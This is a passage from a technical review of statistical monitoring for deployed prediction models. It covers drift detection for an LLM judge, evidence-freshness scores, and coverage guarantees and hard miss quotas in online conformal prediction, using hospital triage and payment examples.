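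Li compared three ways of monitoring the anchor gap, on assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and on summaries (TL;DR). Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. The rolling z-test checks after every new anchor score whether recent gaps differ from the baseline at the 5% level. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Li set using 60 extra streams without drift. The "newer judge" is a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on average. The "stricter prompt" told the original judge to choose the lower score when in doubt.

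| Dataset and test | False alarms without drift | Newer judge detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: betting | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| HelpSteer2: rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| TL;DR: betting | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| TL;DR: rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| TL;DR: Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |

The z-test's detection rates are a poor measure of its sensitivity. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs and after the change in the other 44, which gives the 73% detection rate. So it eventually raised an alarm in every run with a change, and in most runs without one. The betting test needed a median of 498 items to detect the newer judge on HelpSteer2 and 370 to detect the stricter prompt. Both delays are long compared with a 31-round blind period, partly because only every fifth item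 adds an anchor score.

With the stricter prompt, the monitor wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs when the guard window was 50 items, and in 10 when it was 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered the scores more, the longer window removed all such errors. In half of these runs the product had also become worse. When both the judge and the product change, the monitor is designed to report only the change in the judge, so the team would have to fix the judge before trusting the product scores again.

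The product test was less reliable, detecting 41 of 60 real declines on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. Each decline affected one quality score within a single topic. When Li pooled all topics, the test never detected a mild decline of this kind at any sampling rate tried. The whole monitor cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item.

A hospital could have a language model read the case notes and judge whether the shortlist was right, using old confirmed cases as anchors to detect updates to the judge. But old cases can't show whether an unchanged judge is making more errors on new kinds of patients. Li also warns that anchors become outdated if the standard for a good answer changes, and that they are less sensitive to a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

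### Measuring how outdated the evidence is

Banks and hospitals may have to show regulators that they monitor a model even while its outcomes are unknown. Solozobov proposes a score for how well the available evidence supports decisions in the meantime. It has four parts:

- *completeness*, the share of decisions with confirmed outcomes;
- *freshness*, which falls as the newest confirmed outcomes age;
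- *reliability*, how well the model still predicts outcomes;
- *representativeness*, how closely current inputs resemble the reference data.

The score is a weighted average of the four, reduced further if completeness or reliability is below a minimum. Completeness and freshness come from the records. For the other two, Solozobov lists seven kinds of substitute evidence, including disagreement between models, customer complaints and early outcomes, but tests only three: the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of the inputs, and the model's uncertainty.

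The test used 590,540 online card payments over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then altered the data in the next five 30-day windows. "Detected" means the score computed without labels fell more than 0.05 below its value on unaltered data.

| Alteration | Windows detected | Last window: score without labels | Last window: score with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.167 |
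| Noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The last row repeats the stomach-pain example using real payments. Its result follows from the design, because none of the three measures uses labels and the inputs were the same as in the unaltered data.

The 100% detection rates are weak evidence because a bank has no unaltered copy of its payments for comparison, and the experiment includes no false-alarm rate for drift detection. The score also fell by about 0.1 in the first window with noise, even though the noise did not hurt the model's accuracy measure, which was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without.

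Much of the score depends on the assumption that freshness decays by about 2% per day, so 30-day-old outcomes count for 55%. In a simulation without drift, the total score fell below Solozobov's minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. A bank could use such a limit to decide when it needs new outcomes, but it would have to choose the decay rate itself. Solozobov doesn't test which action a low score should trigger.

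### When to lengthen the lists and when only to raise an alarm

Overestimating the risk does less harm than underestimating it. If the hospital raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 because of a false signal, 31 patients get longer lists than necessary, with a miss rate of 2.5% instead of 10%. If it lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 while the clinic is still closed, the lists miss 40% of diagnoses, which adds 9.3 misses in 31 rounds. An estimate made without labels is therefore enough reason to lengthen the lists, but not to shorten them.

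The hospital can do this without losing the long-run limit on misses. It keeps its usual threshold with η = 0.01 and sets a temporary floor at 0.95. Each list uses the higher of the two. For lists issued under the floor, the system updates the usual threshold only after misses. Every miss still raises the threshold, and the ignored hits could only have lowered it. The telescoping sum therefore still gives the earlier maximum of 747 misses in 7,000 rounds, however bad the estimate behind the floor is.

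If the hospital counted the hits during 300 calm rounds with the floor in place, the usual threshold would fall from 0.80 to about 0.58. Once the hospital removed the floor, the lists would miss about 21% of diagnoses.

An estimate is suitable for setting the floor if it gives the size of the change and late labels confirmed it in earlier episodes. The influenza correction could meet this standard after a few seasons. Even then the gain is modest, because a miss rate of 14.8% adds about 1.5 misses during a blind period.

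Other signals, such as a shift in the score distribution, a low evidence score or a change in the judge, should only raise an alarm, because they don't show how many diagnoses the lists are missing. The best response to an alarm is to pay for rapid confirmation of randomly chosen diagnoses. At a miss rate of 40%, the betting test needs only about ten such labels. Some of this random checking has to continue when there is no alarm, because a change like the one in the stomach-pain example never triggers one.

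## What stronger guarantees cost

An adaptive threshold keeps the average miss rate near 10% on any stream, but the risk still quadruples for patients who arrive just after the children's clinic closes. The hospital could ask for a guarantee that covers every stretch of rounds, every patient, or the running count of misses at every moment. Each guarantee either needs an assumption about the drift or leaves something important uncontrolled, and some also make the lists much longer.

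### Five guarantees compared

The table uses the triage delay of d = 30. The every-interval guarantee is the limit on strongly adaptive regret.

| Guarantee | Assumption about drift | What it promises | What it leaves open | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | None | The average miss rate approaches α | Which patients bear the misses, and whether the lists are useful | Adds 0.0044 to the bound for one shared threshold |
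| Every-interval | None | Low excess pinball loss in every stretch | The miss rate itself, if scores cluster near the threshold | Makes the regret limit of a simple gradient update about eight times larger |
| Conditional | A limit on the drift | Each patient's miss probability, given the past, is near α | Any change that exceeds the limit | Lengthens the blind period after a sudden change from one round to 31 |
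| Anytime-valid | None, though some tests need independent cases | A false alarm has a probability of at most 5%, however often the hospital checks | How soon a true alarm comes, and what to do then | Postpones the alarm by 30 rounds, and can break the guarantee if the test takes labels in order of arrival |
| Hard quota | None | The number of misses never exceeds α times the number of rounds | The risk of each patient, and the length of the lists | Makes the first 279 lists full in the known design |

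Only the conditional guarantee protects the individual patient, and it can't do without a limit on the drift.

### Why no method can protect patients in the blind period

Suppose the hospital learns about changes only from labels and wants the miss probability in round 1,001 to be at most 10%, whatever changed the night before. Only nearly full lists can guarantee this.

1. The list in round 1,001 depends on the patient's symptoms, the labels up to round 970 and perhaps a random draw. The labels are the same whether or not anything changed after round 1,000.
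2. For each patient, find the diagnosis that the list is most likely to omit. Let the new distribution keep the symptoms as they were, but give every patient that diagnosis.
3. The system can't see this change, so it issues the same lists as before. Its miss probability is now the largest omission probability, averaged over patients.
4. If that average is at most 10%, every diagnosis must be on the list at least 90% of the time. With 50 possible diagnoses, the average list has at least 45 entries.

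That is as long as the lists from the useless system that issues nine full lists and then an empty one. The same argument applies to every round up to 1,031. Since a change could come before any round, the system would have to issue lists this long all the time, not just after a real change.

Immediate feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the first round after a change still comes before any feedback about that change. Monitoring the inputs doesn't help either, because the symptoms in step 2 stay the same.

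The distribution in step 2 is extreme because it gives each patient whatever the list is most likely to leave out. A hospital that can rule out such a distribution can use shorter lists.

### What a limit on the speed of drift restores

Liang and colleagues measure drift by the KS distance between the score distributions of consecutive rounds. The miss probability of a fixed threshold is the share of scores above that threshold, so it can't change by more than this distance from one round to the next.

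If the distance is at most v per round, a threshold's miss probability can rise by at most 31v between the newest labelled patient and the current one. For v = 0.0001, that is 0.31 percentage points, so the hospital would aim for 9.69% instead of 10%. For v = 0.001, it would aim for 6.9%. If v is above about 0.0032, the margin exceeds the 10% target, and only the full list is certain to meet it. The hospital also needs an allowance for sampling error, since it estimates the old miss probability from a limited number of labels.

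A limit on the total drift can bound only the average deviation, as in the regret bounds for restarts. That is not enough for this purpose. If the distances add up to at most 0.7 over the stream, all of that drift could still happen in one night.

A guarantee that covers sudden changes has to assume a limit on their size. If no change can raise the miss rate at any threshold by more than five points, a threshold with a 5% miss rate before a change will have a miss rate of at most 10% after it. Because the change could come at any time, the threshold must be 0.90 instead of 0.80 even in calm periods, which gives every patient a longer list.

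Planning for a specific scenario can allow shorter lists than planning for every change up to a general limit. The closure of the children's clinic moves the score distribution by a KS distance of 0.75, and a hospital that allowed for every change of that size would need full lists. If it planned only for the closure, it could keep the threshold at 0.95, which misses 2.5% of diagnoses before the closure and 10% after it.

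### A hard quota on misses

The hard quota needs no such assumption because it limits a count instead of a probability. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) caps the total number of misses through each round t at αt, rounded down, on every stream. At α = 0.1, the system is allowed no misses in the first nine rounds, one in the first 10, and 700 in the first 7,000.

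One of Liu's examples is a factory inspection in which a model lists the possible faults of each part. If the list omits the true fault, someone has to correct the error at once. The budget for corrections grows by one for every ten parts. The factory can save unused corrections but can't borrow future ones, so it can run out during the year even if its average error rate for the whole year is low enough.

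Over a long run, lists with exactly the right miss probability almost always break the quota at some point. Suppose every list misses with probability 10%, independently of the others. A single miss in the first nine rounds breaks the quota, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The number of misses keeps fluctuating around αt in later rounds, so the chance of staying within the quota for all 7,000 rounds is only about 1.6%. Liu proves that this chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T as the number of rounds T grows.

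Adaptive conformal inference also exceeds the quota, but only by a limited amount. With immediate labels, γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the excess is never more than 21 misses. Liu tested it on predictions of Californian house prices, with 160 runs of 5,160 homes for each of two models. It exceeded the quota in every run, typically by eight misses at the worst moment and never by more than 12.

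The simplest remedy is a *guard*, which issues the full set whenever another miss would break the quota. It removed every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer for one model and 4.1% longer for the other. These runs processed the homes in random order with immediate labels, so they show how much enforcing the quota lengthens intervals without drift or delay.

### The price in longer lists

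Liu asks how much of this extra length is unavoidable. The benchmark is the smallest average set size that any rule could achieve at a miss probability of α without a quota, and the *price* is the total size above it. The price remains even if the system knows the data distribution perfectly, and how fast it grows depends on when the hospital measures it.

| When the hospital measures the extra size | Growth of the lowest possible price | Value of the expression for T = 7,000 |
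|---|---|---|
| At a final round announced in advance, averaged over runs | log T | 9 |
| At the round where the average over runs is highest | T^(1/3) | 19 |
| At the worst moment of each run, picked afterwards, then averaged | √T | 84 |

The last column shows only how the expressions compare, since the actual price also depends on constants.

The two main ways to stay within the quota both make lists longer. The system can keep some permitted misses in reserve, which makes earlier lists longer than they had to be. It can also lower the miss probability when the reserve runs short and raise it again later. List length usually grows faster and faster as the miss probability falls, so alternating between 5% and 15% produces longer lists on average than staying at 10%.

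The cube root comes from balancing these two penalties. Random fluctuations use up a reserve of L misses in a number of rounds proportional to L². To avoid running out, the system has to lower the miss probability by an amount proportional to 1/L during that period. The penalty per round is proportional to the square of this change, so the penalty per period is about the same for any L. Over T rounds there are about T/L² such periods, so the total penalty is roughly L + T/L², which is lowest when L is proportional to T^(1/3).

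If the hospital knows the final round, the system can use up its reserve before then, leaving only the log T term. But Liu proves that any method with a final penalty of order log T has an average penalty of at least order √(T/log T) at some earlier round.

The √T penalty arises because the hospital picks the worst moment after seeing the results. By chance, some runs have more misses than expected, and the system has to compensate with longer lists. These differences grow like √T and cancel in an average over runs, but not if the hospital picks the worst moment of each run.

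Liu proves these increases in set size for independent, identically distributed data. The lower bounds on the first two also require the size curve to bend around the target, and the matching upper bounds require the thresholds to give the smallest possible sets there. If the curve is a straight line, all three increases stay below the size of one full set. This happens when the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and the score gives no information about it. In that case, the pattern of nine full sets and an empty one is as good as any other.

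### The counting rule and the barrier rule

The *counting rule* achieves the log T overhead when the final round is known in advance. It considers every sequence of hits and misses that could complete the stream without breaking the quota and would use all of it by the end. It then sets the miss probability for the next list to the share of these sequences that begin with a miss.

In a stream of 20 rounds, for example, suppose the quota allows no misses before round 10, a total of one through round 19, and a total of two by round 20. Ten sequences use both misses, each with one miss in rounds 10 to 19 and the other in round 20. One of the ten has a miss in round 10, so the miss probability in that round is 1/10. If round 10 is a hit, nine sequences remain and the probability in round 11 is 1/9, and so on.

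In round 20, every remaining sequence has a miss, so the last patient gets an empty list. The same happens in the triage stream, where the 700th miss becomes available only in round 7,000 and the rule requires using it. A hospital would issue an ordinary list instead, which can't break the quota.

The *barrier rule* doesn't need to know the final round. It tracks the reserve G, which is αt minus the number of misses so far, and keeps it between 0 and a ceiling L = 4 + t^(1/3), with the cube root rounded up. It gives each possible reserve z between these limits a value of z(L − z), which is highest in the middle and zero at both ends. At α = 0.1, the two possible results of the next round then have the weights

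- hit: 0.9 × value of (G + 0.1);
- miss: 0.1 × value of (G − 0.9).

The miss probability is the weight of a miss divided by the sum of both. In round 991, the ceiling is 14.

| Misses in the first 990 rounds | Reserve | Miss probability of the next list |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 92 | 7 | 9.9% |
| 86 | 13 | 17.8% |

The rule issues the full list when a miss would bring the reserve to zero or below, and an empty list when a hit would bring it to the ceiling. Two patients with the same symptoms can therefore face very different risks, depending on how earlier cases happened to turn out.

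Both rules choose a miss probability, which the system must then convert into a threshold. Liu does this using the ranks of past scores, as in split conformal prediction. With 200 past scores, a miss probability of 5% corresponds to rank 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so the system uses the 191st smallest score with probability 0.95 and the 190th otherwise. This estimate adds at most a term of order log T to the penalty for the stronger guarantee.

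In a simulation of 16,380 rounds with α = 0.1, the counting rule had added the length of about 0.9 full intervals by the end. The barrier rule added at most 18.9, although a policy designed for that number of rounds added less than 5.7. The barrier rule's growth rate is the best, but that doesn't make it the best choice for a stream of realistic length. Still, its added length was only about 0.1% of the total. On the house-price data, its intervals were 1.3% and 1.8% shorter than those of the guarded adaptive method.

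### What happens to the quota when the data drift

The quota holds even if the data aren't independent or identically distributed. The system issues an incomplete list only if a miss wouldn't put it over the quota, so it stays within the quota even if every incomplete list misses.

The extra list length has no such protection. Suppose the hospital puts a guard around a fixed threshold, and the clinic's closure raises that threshold's miss rate to 40%. Once the reserve is gone, only 25% of patients can get incomplete lists if the overall miss rate is to stay at 10% (0.25 × 40% = 10%). The other 75% get the full list until the hospital recalibrates. If incomplete lists always missed, 90% of patients would get the full list. Until recalibration, the total extra length grows in proportion to T, far faster than any of the three amounts above.

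The lower limits for stable streams also apply to any method designed for drift that satisfies the quota on every stream, because those streams include stable ones.

The quota is also consistent with the argument about the blind period, because it doesn't bound anyone's risk. If the hospital has built up a reserve of 12 misses by giving earlier patients longer lists, all 12 can fall on the next patients after the clinic closes.

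### The quota with late labels

When labels arrive 30 rounds late, the number of misses so far is unknown. Liu therefore runs 31 interleaved copies of the system, each with its own quota and past scores, so that each copy's miss count is up to date whenever its turn comes. If every copy stays within its quota, so does the whole stream, because rounding down the 31 quotas and then adding them can't give more than adding them first and then rounding down.

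Each of the 31 copies must issue full lists in its first nine rounds, so the first 9 × 31 = 279 patients get the full list. The barrier rule also keeps the reserve above zero in the tenth round, which raises the number to 310.

Rounding also leaves some of the quota unusable. Each copy handles 225 or 226 patients and may miss at most 22 diagnoses, so the total allowed is 682 misses instead of 700. With the barrier rule, each copy also holds its own reserve, and the stream could end with as few as 372 misses.

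For a fixed delay d, the three quantities grow with T as before, but Liu's upper bounds contain extra factors of d + 1, (d + 1)^(2/3) and √(d + 1). For the triage delay, d = 30, so these factors are 31, about 10 and about 5.6.

The hospital could meet the quota without issuing 279 full lists at the start. If it used a single count and treated every pending incomplete list as a miss until its label arrived, it could issue its first incomplete list in round 10. If incomplete lists miss 10% of the time, about 108 of the first 279 patients would get a useful shortlist. But the system would still need a reserve of about 28 misses before it could issue incomplete lists in every round. Building that reserve would still take 279 full lists, spread over more than 1,000 rounds. Liu doesn't analyse this variant, so the proven results on what stronger guarantees require don't apply to it.

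A fixed allowance above the quota would avoid most of these full lists. With one shared working level, γ = 0.005 and a delay of 30 rounds, the number of misses never exceeds αt by more than 48. A factory that starts with 48 corrections in stock could therefore use the ordinary delayed update.

### Restarts and unused quota

Liu also considers a stream with several stable periods. At the start of each period, the barrier rule restarts with no past scores and a reserve of zero, and the hospital can retrain the model. Each period has its own quota, and the quotas again add up to no more than the overall quota.

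A restart therefore discards any unused misses, so a system with seven in reserve when it restarts in round 1,001 can't use them in the new period. Each new period also starts with full lists again. With seven periods and 31 copies, at least 7 × 279 = 1,953 patients would get the full list, which is 28% of the stream.

The quota depends only on the total number of misses, so the hospital could discard the old scores but keep the old count. The new period would then start with seven misses in reserve.

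For N periods and immediate labels, the worst-case expected regret against the best rule for each period is at most of order N^(2/3) × T^(1/3). With seven periods, this expression is about 3.7 times as large as with one. The proof requires the hospital to fix the restart dates in advance, and it doesn't cover unknown change points or gradual drift. If an alarm triggers the restart, the overall quota still holds, but the regret bound does not.

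### Controlling the risk of a policy that keeps learning

A stronger guarantee for each round is possible when the system causes the drift. For example, a model might choose each patient's test and learn from the results. Each update changes which tests the hospital performs, and therefore the data for the next update. This is called *feedback covariate shift*. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the risk of each new policy at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

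Their theory allows this shift and no other. The patients must keep coming from the same distribution, and a given test on a given patient must keep the same distribution of losses. The hospital also needs:

- a record of how likely each earlier policy was to choose each test;
- a finite set of candidate policies that give every test a positive probability;
- a fallback policy whose risk it knows to be at most α.

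The earlier policies must also settle near one reference policy as the data accumulate, so the theory doesn't cover a policy that keeps changing by large amounts.

The method chooses a new policy in three steps.

1. It estimates each candidate's risk as a weighted average of past losses. A past case gets more weight if the candidate would have been likely to produce it. The weights take account of all the orders in which the past policies could have produced the cases, which is too much to calculate exactly, so an iterative algorithm approximates them. The next, unseen case counts as the worst possible loss.
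2. It estimates how far these averages could be below the true risks. To do this, it multiplies each case's contribution to the error by a random number, adds up the results for every candidate and records the largest total. After many repetitions, the value that only a share δ of these totals exceeds becomes the safety margin.
3. It picks a candidate whose estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If there is none, it uses the fallback.

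Using the largest error over all candidates matters because the candidate with the lowest estimated risk is often one whose risk was underestimated by chance.

The guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning it holds in the limit as the data accumulate. It applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1, up to ten of 100 updates could exceed the target on average.

Late labels should do less harm here than in the triage stream. The hospital knows exactly how its policies have changed, so it can reweight old cases correctly, and the delay mainly means it has fewer labeled cases. If the children's clinic closes, however, the patient population changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

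Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks.

| Task | Risk | Target α and permitted failure rate δ | Did the policy learn from its own data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 0.04 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Choosing investments | Probability of choosing the worst one | 0.1 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Safety questions for a language model | Error rate among answered questions | 0.1 and 0.2 | No, the sequence of models was fixed |
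| Medical answers | Share of retained claims that are false | Several targets and 0.2 | No, nothing changed |

On the first three tasks, the method had the lowest risk of the methods compared, including rolling risk control, and met the target with the intended frequency. Excessive caution can also lower risk, so the medical answers are a useful check. On that task, the method kept the share of false claims at or below every target and was less conservative than an established method with the same kind of guarantee for independent data. But only the first two tasks involved the feedback the theory addresses, and none of the four tested a change in the incoming cases.
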